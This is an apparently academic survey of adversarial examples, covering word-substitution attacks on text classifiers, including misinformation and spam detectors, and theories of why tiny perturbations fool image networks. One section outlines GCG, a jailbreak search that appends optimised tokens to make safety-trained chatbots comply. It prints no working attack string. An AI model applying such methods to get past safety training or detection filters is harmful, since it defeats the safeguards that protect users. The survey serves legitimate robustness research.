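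| terrific | (1.6, 0.5) | (1.2, 0.2) | 1.30 | −0.14 |

The estimated increase in loss is by far the largest for "terrific", but that swap lowers the loss and makes the classifier more confident that the review is positive. The gradient omits the term d₁², which is 0.04 for "decent" but 1.44 for "terrific". The best choice is "decent", which raises the loss to 0.71, just past the point (0.69) where the label changes to "negative". Smaller steps would reduce the error from curvature, but there is no word halfway to "terrific". Attackers usually use the estimates to make a shortlist, run the model on the most promising swaps, and recalculate the gradient after each change.

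Ebrahimi and colleagues did not measure how far off their estimates were, but their attack, which changed individual characters, succeeded on 98.16% of the news stories. The classifier read the stories letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. Changing one letter of the word "mood" made it label a story about Soweto "Sci/Tech" instead of "World", with 95% confidence. To combine several changes, they used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partly altered texts at each step instead of only the best one.

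Adversarial training on real character changes reduced this to 69.32%. Training on noise added to the embeddings, which is closer to what developers do for images, reduced it only to 87.43%. The noise mostly produces points that don't correspond to any character, so much of that training probably used inputs that an attacker could never submit.

Attacks that replaced whole words were much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to be close in meaning to the original and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. With one or two swaps, they could change the label of only 41 film-review sentences, or 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

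### Word substitution, step by step

Later attacks on whole words mostly don't use gradients. They need only the classifier's probabilities, so they also work as black-box attacks. The best known is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. As an invented example of how it works, suppose a classifier gives the review "A charming and funny film" a 0.96 probability of being positive.

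The attacker first deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability falls. The probability is 0.71 without "charming", 0.83 without "funny", and 0.95 without "film". "Charming" has the most influence, so the attacker starts with it. The attack skips function words such as "a" and "and" because replacing them often makes the sentence ungrammatical.

Next, the attacker looks up the 50 nearest words to "charming" in a set of embeddings built for finding synonyms. A part-of-speech check removes "charm", which is a noun. A second model compares each altered sentence with the original and removes those whose meaning differs too much. Suppose "delightful" and "cute" remain, and the classifier gives the altered reviews probabilities of 0.94 and 0.78 of being positive. Neither word changes the label, so the attacker keeps "cute", which lowered the probability more. The attacker then tries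 replacements for "funny". "Amusing" lowers the probability to 0.66 and "comical" lowers it to 0.47. The classifier now labels "A cute and comical film" negative, and the attack stops. If several replacements had changed the label, the attacker would have chosen the one that kept the sentence closest to the original.

This search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best option for each word and never revisits that choice. It can miss combinations that would have worked, but trying every combination isn't feasible. A text of W words with T substitutes for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions, or about 3.7 million billion for 20 words with five substitutes each.

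On film reviews averaging 215 words, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, using 1,134 queries per review. In tests on classifiers that detect misinformation, *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) found that most successful examples differed from the original by only one word.

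### Other ways to search

BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) keeps the greedy search but gets its replacements from BERT. BERT learned by filling in hidden words, so it can suggest words that fit the whole sentence, whereas a synonym list offers the same words in every context. The attacker leaves the original word visible while BERT makes its suggestions, because if the last word of "I like the cat" were hidden, "dog" would fit just as well. BERT also rates antonyms as good fits, so for sentiment classifiers the attack removes them with a dictionary.

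Evolutionary attacks work on many altered versions of the text at once. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) uses particle swarm optimisation (PSO). The attack begins with 60 copies of the text, each with one word replaced at random. In each round, a copy may take words from its own best version so far and from the best version found by any copy, and it may also get a new random replacement. The search ranges widely at first and later concentrates around the best version. The replacements come from HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into about 2,000 basic units. Two words can replace each other if they share a sense made of the same units.

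The table's success rates and query counts for the three attacks come from *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023), which tested all three on the same four classifiers. The two tasks were spotting propaganda in single sentences and recognising highly partisan news articles. The shares of words changed come from Li and colleagues and from Zang and colleagues, who attacked BERT classifiers of film reviews. Zang and colleagues used only texts of up to 100 words and discarded results with more than a quarter of the words changed, so the figure for PSO isn't strictly comparable.

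| Attack | Sentences: success | Queries | Articles: success | Queries | Words changed in film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 72% | 62 | 77% | 793 | 6.1% |
| PSO | 68% | 100 | 40% | 309 | 3.7% |
| BERT-Attack | 72% | 76 | 90% | 910 | 4.4% |

BERT-Attack looks best overall, but the attacks differ in the replacements they permit as well as in how they search. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) compared several searches using the same lists of replacements. Against a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, with replacements from HowNet, TextFooler's greedy search succeeded on 91.9% of reviews with 364 queries each, while PSO succeeded on 96.6% but needed 62,346 queries. When they allowed only close neighbours in an embedding space, the success rate fell to 33.7% for the greedy search and 47.2% for PSO. The permitted replacements affected the success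 rate far more than the search method did.

Zang and colleagues found an average of 11 to 14 substitutes per word using HowNet, compared with three or four using a thesaurus. HowNet's substitutes for "pie" in "pie dish" included cheese, popcorn, ham, chocolate and dozens of other words. Swaps like these preserve a review's sentiment, which is all the experiment required, but they change the sentence's meaning.

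The query counts for PSO also differ between the two comparisons, from 309 to 62,346. The length of the search is adjustable, so the software in the first comparison probably stopped much earlier, which would also explain the low success rate on articles. Beam search may be the better choice, because PSO needed on average 6.3 times as many queries as the widest beam search that Yoo and colleagues tried, for a success rate 1.2% higher. Beam search also changed the fewest words. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search or PSO for short texts, and TextFooler's faster search for long ones.

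Newer attacks involve the same trade-offs. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports an evolutionary attack that reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95% to 73%, while two earlier attacks reduced it to 82% and 83%. But the new attack changed more of the words (12%, compared with 7% or 8%) and used more queries (218, compared with 123 and 27).

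An attacker can also do much of the work in advance by training a model to propose replacements. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded such a model when the classifier's confidence in the right label fell and the meaning stayed similar. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the trained model reduced BERT's accuracy to about 2% within 20 queries per text. The 20 queries don't include the training, which also requires access to the classifier or a copy of it.

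Larger classifiers are not necessarily harder to attack. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* compared BERT with the 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma. The Gemma models classified ordinary texts slightly better, but BERT was more robust than either of them to the best attack in three of the four tasks.

### What takes the place of a norm

An image attack limits the size of its perturbation with a single number, ε, which makes the limit easy to check. Text has no equivalent number, so attackers combine several limits.

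The simplest measure of how much an attack changes a text is the number of edits. An attacker may count changed words, or use the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of characters one must add, remove or replace to turn one text into the other. This suits misspellings but is a poor measure of changes in meaning. Changing "she" to "he" takes one character edit, but Zang and colleagues point out that it changes the correct answer for a classifier that identifies gender. Replacing "funny" with "amusing" takes several character edits but barely changes the meaning.

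Embedding distance is an attempt to measure meaning. Attackers usually use cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = e_a · e_b / (‖e_a‖‖e_b‖),

which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Length has no effect on it. In the earlier example, "terrific" has a similarity of 0.94 to "good" and "fine" only 0.82, although "terrific" lies twice as far away. Ordinary embeddings have a worse problem: they often put opposites close together, because people use "good" and "bad" in the same kinds of sentence. TextFooler therefore uses embeddings that researchers have adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

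Sentence similarity applies the same formula to whole sentences, after a separate model converts each into a vector. It can detect a replacement that is a synonym in general but wrong in context. Some attacks also run a grammar checker.

All of these limits need thresholds, and the thresholds largely decide the success rate. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether altered texts kept their meaning, and set the thresholds where most would agree. This meant a similarity of at least 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They also rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. On five sets of texts, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from between 85% and 95% to between 5% and 15%. Most of the fall came from the word threshold, and removing the grammar check made almost no difference. (Even so, changing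 "film" to "films" in one negative review was enough to make BERT call it positive.)

The looser thresholds had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's developers had reported higher success rates than an earlier attack that used a genetic algorithm. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same limits, the genetic algorithm succeeded slightly more often, with 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones, though it needed at least 40 times as many queries. High success rates for word substitution therefore partly reflect how much damage to the text the experimenter was willing to accept. A larger survey, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), found that people put 28% of altered texts in a different class from the original.

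The lack of a common budget makes defence harder too. Developers can train an image model against any change within ε, but a text model trained on one kind of edit may remain open to another. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested spam detectors for text messages, including phone apps and commercial services, and found every one vulnerable to altered messages. When they trained their own detectors on some attacks, the protection carried over almost completely to similar edits but poorly to homoglyphs (characters that look like others but have different codes).

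### Token search on safety-trained models

Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot often has no human reader to satisfy, and can then ignore the limits on meaning and grammar. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used this freedom in greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds a run of tokens to a request and repeatedly replaces tokens in it to make a compliant answer more probable. GCG uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, much as HotFlip does, then tests some of them on the model. The resulting string usually looks like gibberish. Some of the strings worked for many different requests and on models other than the ones used to compute them.

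*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) tested the method on open models of several sizes and found that its success rate falls as models get larger. The paper attributes this to larger models having a more complicated loss, which would make the gradient less accurate at predicting the effect of swapping a whole token. Differences in safety training might also contribute.

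Measured success rates also depend on how researchers count successes. A common shortcut checks only how the reply begins, but a reply can open agreeably and then contain nothing useful. Success rates were substantially lower when researchers used GPT-4o to judge the content of the replies. A variant of the search that sometimes accepts a worse swap to escape dead ends did well by the shortcut but gained little under this stricter test. Attacks succeeded considerably more often on programming requests than on prompts written to test safety.

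Because the search needs gradients, an attacker who lacks a model's parameters has to compute the string on a surrogate and rely on transfer.

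## Why small changes are enough in high dimensions

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks, consists of 150,528 numbers. The simplest explanation of adversarial examples is that tiny changes to so many numbers can add up to a large effect. Goodfellow and colleagues gave this explanation in the paper that introduced the fast gradient sign method. Even if the score is linear, an attacker who changes every input by ε can lower it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as in the three-pixel example. With d inputs and weights of average size m, that is εmd, which grows in proportion to d while the L∞ budget ε stays the same.

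Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and the budget is 2/255, or two brightness steps. The attacker can then lower the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255, or about 11.8. If every input instead goes up or down by 2/255 at random, each one raises or lowers the score by 0.000078, and most of these effects cancel. The sum of d independent effects is typically only √d times as large as one of them, which here is 388 × 0.000078, or about 0.03. The attacker's change is therefore √d = 388 times as effective as a random change of the same size. In a three-pixel picture, it would be only 1.7 times as effective.

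If the right answer's score leads by 1, the attacker can overturn it by changing each input by a sixth of a brightness step. Random noise at the full budget would do the same only if its effect on the score fell 33 standard deviations from the average, which in practice never happens. Noise would typically move the score by 1 only if it changed each input by about 66 of the 255 brightness steps, which anyone would notice.

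### An objection to the linear argument

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score is also a sum over all the inputs, so it may grow with d as fast as the attacker's change does. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, once at 28 × 28 pixels and once at 200 × 200, and both got 2.7% of the digits wrong. Making them misclassify 99% took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small pictures and 31 for the large ones. That is roughly 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having fifty times as many inputs did not help the attacker.

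They also constructed a linear classification problem, using 10,000-pixel pictures, that had no adversarial examples. The left half of every picture was random noise, and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half. To reach the boundary between the classes, an attacker had to turn the right half grey, which would leave a person unable to tell the class either.

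The linear argument therefore depends on another premise, that ordinary pictures align with the weights much less closely than the perturbation does. A change of 11.8 easily overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 500, and we can't tell from the argument alone how large a lead to expect.

Deep networks are not linear, which raises a separate doubt about the linear explanation. Many consist of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) worked out exactly where the pieces begin and end. A picture and its adversarial version usually lay on different pieces, and there were more bends between pieces along the attack direction than along a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. That conclusion may be too strong, since a path with many slight bends can still be nearly straight. But the bends do matter, because a single-step attack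 often fails where ten smaller steps succeed.

### Errors under random noise

Enough random noise does cause errors. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) used those errors to predict the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

For a linear model the prediction is exact. Suppose someone adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every input. The noise moves the picture towards or away from the boundary by a random distance, which also has standard deviation σ, whatever the number of inputs. If a share μ of the noisy copies ends up on the wrong side, the L2 distance from the original picture to the boundary must be

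−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share μ of the curve below it. For an error rate of 1% this point is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the boundary is 0.23 away. The noisy copies themselves are much further from the original, at a typical distance of σ√d. For the small CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 inputs, that is 5.54. An error rate of just 1% at a distance of 5.54 therefore implies that there is an error more than 20 times closer.

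Ford and colleagues checked this on several networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that projected gradient descent could find. Most of the results were close to the linear prediction. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of the noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different wrong label only 0.024 away, so the noise error rate for one label does not show how close errors with other labels are. The model with adversarial training departed furthest from the prediction, with errors further away than the formula implied.

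These results suggest that a nearly flat boundary is enough for adversarial examples to exist, provided the network makes occasional errors on noisy inputs.

### Concentration of measure

A flat boundary is the best case. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues also use, if noisy copies land in a set of errors with probability μ, at least half of them lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of that set, whatever its shape. This holds for any model, but it bounds the distance from the noisy copies, not from the original picture.

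The inequality is one example of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that is not extremely small. On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface includes only points above a height of 0.98. In 500 dimensions, a 1% cap extends down to a height of about 0.10. Nearly all the surface there is close to the equator, so nearly all of it is close to the cap.

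Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used such spheres to study the effect by itself. Their inputs were random points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the model had to classify each point by sphere. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. But an attack that moved points along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

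They proved that for any model with accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p)/√d.

With d = 500, this is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million, so making errors a hundred thousand times rarer little more than doubles the distance. The networks they trained came close to this limit, despite ranging from a single layer of squared terms to a network with 29 million parameters.

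The theorem assumes that the model makes some errors, but a model can avoid errors on this task. With unlimited training data, the simple model learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. With a million training examples, its error rate was far too small to measure, yet most of its 500 coefficients were wrong and attacks succeeded. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another way to construct a robust classifier for the two spheres. Vulnerability on the spheres therefore comes from imperfect learning, although a model must learn almost perfectly to avoid it.

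### Whether adversarial examples are inevitable

A stronger theorem applies even to a perfect classifier. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, considered pictures in a cube, where each value lies between 0 and 1. The classifier divides the cube into one region per class, and the class in question gets at most half of the volume. Let U be the highest density that this class reaches anywhere, on a scale where an even spread over the whole cube has density 1. A random picture from the class is then either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance ε, with a probability of at least

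1 − U · e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

(This is the form of the bound in Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*.)

If the class is spread evenly, U = 1, and the probability is at least 99.3% at ε = 1. For a photograph with 150,528 values, an L2 change of 1 is 0.0026 per value, which is less than one brightness step. But pictures spread evenly over the cube look like television static. If the class instead uses only the darker half of each value's range, its density is 2ᵈ, and the bound guarantees nothing until the L2 change reaches about 182, or 0.47 per value. A change that large is enough to replace almost the whole picture. Photographs of real objects occupy a far smaller part of the cube than the class in this example.

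The bound is also weak for L∞ budgets. At 4/255, the budget of the main ImageNet leaderboard, it gives no guarantee even when U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues show that some ways of dividing the cube come close to the L∞ limit, so the weakness is not only due to a loose proof.

A class can still be vulnerable when the bound guarantees nothing. If cats and dogs both filled the darker half of the cube, the theorem would apply again inside that half, with all the distances halved. Robustness depends on whether the classes occupy small regions that are well apart. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a region of exponentially small volume. It also gives a stricter condition, involving the separation between classes, that ensures a robust classifier exists. For a finite set of examples,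 *Concave Certificates* (2026) gives a concentration condition that is both necessary and sufficient. But it defines the condition relative to a particular classifier, so it can't show in advance whether a collection of pictures allows a robust one.

To test the assumptions on real pictures, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes, which changed the number of inputs but not the subject. As the resolution rose, the share of the space that each class occupied shrank exponentially, which is the opposite of what most inevitability theorems assume. Yet attacks became easier, on both standard networks and more robust ones. Targeted attacks needed only slightly larger changes than untargeted ones, and this gap narrowed as resolution rose. The number of inputs therefore seems to matter in practice, but the theorems don't explain why. The researchers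 leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

An earlier experiment suggests that the cause is training. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. This adds inputs but no information, and they proved that it only rescales the best achievable robustness. Standard classifiers nevertheless became much easier to attack. After adversarial training the difference disappeared, and each doubling of the picture's width doubled the L2 change that an attacker needed, consistent with the theorem. They also found that CIFAR-10 photographs were far more vulnerable than enlarged digits with almost the same number of inputs, even after adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater variety within each class of photographs.

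Gilmer and colleagues also found that training leaves errors closer to the pictures than geometry requires. For handwritten digits, they constructed a set of errors that covered 1% of the pictures and was 6.59 away on average. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away, a difference that the error rate alone cannot explain.

Nobody has shown that adversarial examples are unavoidable for natural images. Shafahi and colleagues call the question ill-posed because the limit depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the sphere result as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical attacks by itself. A theorem that adversarial examples are unavoidable for every classifier would also apply to human vision, so researchers can test that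 claim on people.

Some newer theory relies on randomness in the model rather than in the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks with random weights. But training changes the weights, so the result does not carry over directly to trained networks.

### Boundaries that run close to the data

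If natural images occupy a small part of the space, a classifier's behaviour in the rest of it hardly affects its accuracy. Two explanations of adversarial examples start from this idea.

Tanay and Griffin call their explanation boundary tilting. Suppose, for example, that cats have x₁ = 1, dogs have x₁ = −1, and a second input x₂ is almost exactly 0 in every picture. The scores s = x₁ and s = x₁ + 10x₂ classify these pictures identically. But every picture is at a distance of 1 from the first score's boundary and only 1/√101, or about 0.1, from the second's, which an attacker can cross mainly by changing x₂. The second boundary is tilted so that it runs close to the data, and this takes only two dimensions. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the data vary a thousand times less in one direction than in another, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along that direction changes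 the label of only 0.2% of the pictures.

This account predicts that attacks will exploit directions in which ordinary pictures hardly vary, and that the strongest adversarial examples result from overfitting, in which a model fits accidental details of its training data. Regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions, should then reduce them. Tanay and Griffin confirmed this for linear classifiers, but Goodfellow and colleagues found that standard kinds of regularisation did not make deep networks much less vulnerable.

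Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) describe a curved version in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They observe that natural images lie near a surface, or manifold, with perhaps a tenth or a hundredth as many dimensions as the input space. In their model, training first pulls the decision boundary in until it runs along this surface, then makes shallow dimples in the boundary so that each training image falls on the correct side. The shortest path from an image across the boundary is then perpendicular to the surface.

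The model makes several predictions:

- Perturbations should point mostly away from the surface, and should therefore look like noise instead of like the target class.
- An attack that has to stay on the surface should need a bigger change, and the change should look meaningful.
- Adversarial training should deepen the dimples, so that attacks on robust models run partly along the surface and begin to resemble the target class.

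Shamir and colleagues tested the first two by approximating the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them. In their examples, the part of a perturbation that pointed off the surface was nearly enough by itself to change the label, while the part along the surface barely affected the scores. Attacks confined to the surface needed much larger changes, and these looked meaningful. One turned a plane into a bird by recolouring it and shortening its wings. The evidence for the two stages of training is weaker. In a CIFAR-10 network, the average distance to the boundary fell quickly at first and then levelled off, but it was already small before training began.

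Leaving the surface can't be the whole explanation, because the attack on the concentric spheres stayed on them. But each sphere's surface has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, so at any point only one dimension leads off it. The two accounts may describe different kinds of data.

Stevinson and colleagues complain that explanations based on geometry and boundaries give few quantitative predictions about what an attack will look like. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, see no consensus on the basic mechanism. Both groups look for this mechanism in how networks store features.

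### How large a smooth model has to be

Even if a robust classifier is possible, a model may be too small to represent it. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) relates a model's size to its Lipschitz constant L, the most its output can change per unit of L2 distance between inputs. If L is small, a small perturbation can change the output only slightly. Fitting n training examples takes roughly n parameters. Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting them while keeping L small takes about nd, where d is the input dimension, and that, in general, a model with p parameters that fits them has an L of at least the order of √(nd/p).

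The proof assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, which here means that any smooth function is nearly constant over most of the data. The chance that a given function fits n random labels is then at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². The proof also assumes that the labels contain random noise, that the model's training error is below the noise level, and that its weights are not enormous. The theorem gives only a minimum size, so a large model can still be far from smooth.

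Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with real networks but call the comparison highly speculative. For the 60,000 MNIST digits, they replace d with an effective dimension of 15 to 150, because the pictures vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. That gives one to ten million parameters. In experiments by Madry's group, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate a minimum of 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust models of the time had 100 million to one billion.

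The ImageNet figure depends heavily on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke assume it is a couple of orders of magnitude below the 200,000 or so values in a picture, but they also mention a published estimate of about 40. With 14 million pictures, an effective dimension of 40 would give a minimum of 560 million parameters, a size that some robust models had already reached.

Later work weakens the law for data that do not satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a lower bound of order √(n/p) for any data, so about n parameters may be enough. Another bound, of order n^(1/d), does not depend on the size of the model. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects this second bound to robustness on new data, which the original law does not cover. The bound keeps the same order over all smooth functions, but depends on the size of the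 perturbation when only functions with low error are considered. In high dimensions, n^(1/d) is a weak restriction. For 14 million pictures with an effective dimension of 40, it is about 1.5, which does not rule out a smooth model that fits them all.

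## Which features of a model attacks exploit

Two other explanations of adversarial examples address which small changes work and why. The first is that attacks reverse faint patterns in the data that do help to tell the classes apart. The second is that the network stores so many features in so few dimensions that changing some of them disturbs others.

### Useful features that a small change can reverse

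The explanation from the data comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.

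It is robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

Suppose the classes are cats (+1) and dogs (−1), and a picture has two measurements. Ear shape, x₁, averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A faint fur texture, x₂, averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Texture alone classifies 98% of pictures correctly, compared with 84% for ear shape, and once both are scaled its usefulness is 0.89, compared with 0.71. But an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.2 can reduce the usefulness of texture to −0.89, so that it indicates the wrong class for 98% of pictures, while the same budget only reduces the usefulness of ear shape to 0.57.

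Standard training rewards accuracy, so the model learns to use both the ear and texture measurements. If the two vary independently within each class, the best weight for each is its average divided by its variance, which gives the score s = x₁ + 40x₂ and an accuracy of 98.7%. A typical cat, (1, 0.1), scores 5. Lowering both values by 0.2 gives (0.8, −0.1), which scores −3.2, so the model classifies the picture as a dog although the ears have hardly changed. A model that ignored texture would resist this attack but would classify only 84% of ordinary pictures correctly. Adversarial training may lower accuracy on ordinary pictures for the same reason.

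In Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, by contrast, the input that the attacker changes carries no information about the class.

### Training on mislabelled pictures

To find out whether real attacks change useful features, Ilyas and colleagues trained models on nothing but adversarial examples:

1. Train a standard classifier on ordinary pictures.
2. Choose a target class for each training picture, and compute a small perturbation that makes the classifier give that answer.
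3. Relabel the altered picture with the target class. A person now sees, for example, a cat labelled "dog".
4. Train a new model from scratch on these pictures and labels.
5. Test the new model on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

If the perturbations only exploited flaws in the original classifier, the new model would learn nothing about real dogs. The table gives the new model's accuracy on ordinary pictures from CIFAR-10 and from a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

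| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random target for each picture | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The version with fixed targets is the stricter test, because every cat gets the same wrong label, so a model that relied on what a person would recognise in the pictures would learn the wrong answers. In the two-measurement example, the altered cats average (0.8, −0.1) and are labelled "dog", while the altered dogs average (−0.8, 0.1) and are labelled "cat". A new model trained on them learns the score −0.8x₁ + 40x₂. Its weight on ear shape (x₁) has the wrong sign, but it still classifies about 93% of ordinary pictures correctly because texture (x₂) outweighs ear shape.

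The online journal Distill published several responses in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found a weakness in the version with random targets. An attack also shifts the robust features slightly towards the target class. Random labels are otherwise unrelated to those features, so a new model can learn from this shift. Goh attributes at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy to this leakage. Leakage can't explain the result with fixed targets, because the robust features there still strongly indicate the original class.

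Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model on unaltered pictures that were all mislabelled, and it too did well on correctly labelled ones. He regards the relabelling experiment as a special case of learning from errors. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who ran that experiment, reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that a model's errors also contain useful features. If a model mistakes a horse on grass for a frog because frogs often appear against green, a new model trained on that label can learn to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognise real frogs. On this reading, Wallace's result supports their account, but it also means that the effect is not limited to adversarial examples.

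Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the non-robust features from the data. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted it until it produced the same response in a robust model's last hidden layer as the training picture did. Standard training on the adjusted pictures produced a model with some robustness, but how much is in doubt. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and measured a robust accuracy of only 2.0% at a budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. They found that the adjusted pictures still contained non-robust features.

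### Attacks that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack doesn't have to change any useful feature. He trained ten more networks in the same way as the attacked model f, from different random starting points, and searched for a perturbation that minimises

L(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y),

where t is the target class, y the right label and fᵢ one of the ten networks. A low value means that f gives the wrong answer while the others still give the right one. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. The figures are for CIFAR-10 and an L∞ budget of 8/255.

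| | Projected gradient descent | Attack designed not to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked model | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success on a newly trained model | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures after training on the relabelled attacks | 23.7% | 2.5% |

The 2.5% is far below chance because the new model learned what a person would have learned from those pictures, which was to give every class the wrong label. Even with ordinary projected gradient descent, the new model in this test gave the shifted label more often (40.4%) than the right one (23.7%). With an L2 budget, it gave the right label slightly more often (33.2% to 27.3%). How much a model relies on non-robust features rather than visible ones therefore seems to depend on the attack and its budget.

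Nakkiran also made a dataset that has no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. Every picture was almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted nearly all 10,000 examples, including those with wrong labels. It then failed on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data, and became vulnerable by overfitting to the wrong labels.

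He also considers the formal definition of a non-robust feature empty, because anyone can make a robust feature non-robust without changing its value on the data. For example, Tanay and Griffin's score x₁ + 10x₂ includes a useless part, x₂, that is close to 0 in every ordinary picture. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition permits such mixtures, but mixtures can't explain the relabelling result. An attack would reverse only x₂, so a new model would learn x₁ with the wrong label and fail on ordinary pictures.

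In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues say they only ever claimed that some adversarial examples come from useful features, which would still mean that repairing a model's flaws isn't enough to make it robust. They add that Nakkiran's attacks don't transfer and that a new model trained on them learns nothing, as they would expect if transfer depends on shared features.

Crawford and colleagues later measured how common the two kinds of attack are. They call examples that don't change the features of the data "adversarial bugs". For each adversarial example, they measured how much the perturbation changed the average output of four other networks, trained identically from different starting points. They divided this change by the typical difference in output between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A value near 1 means the other networks also assign the picture to another class, and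 a value near 0 indicates a bug.

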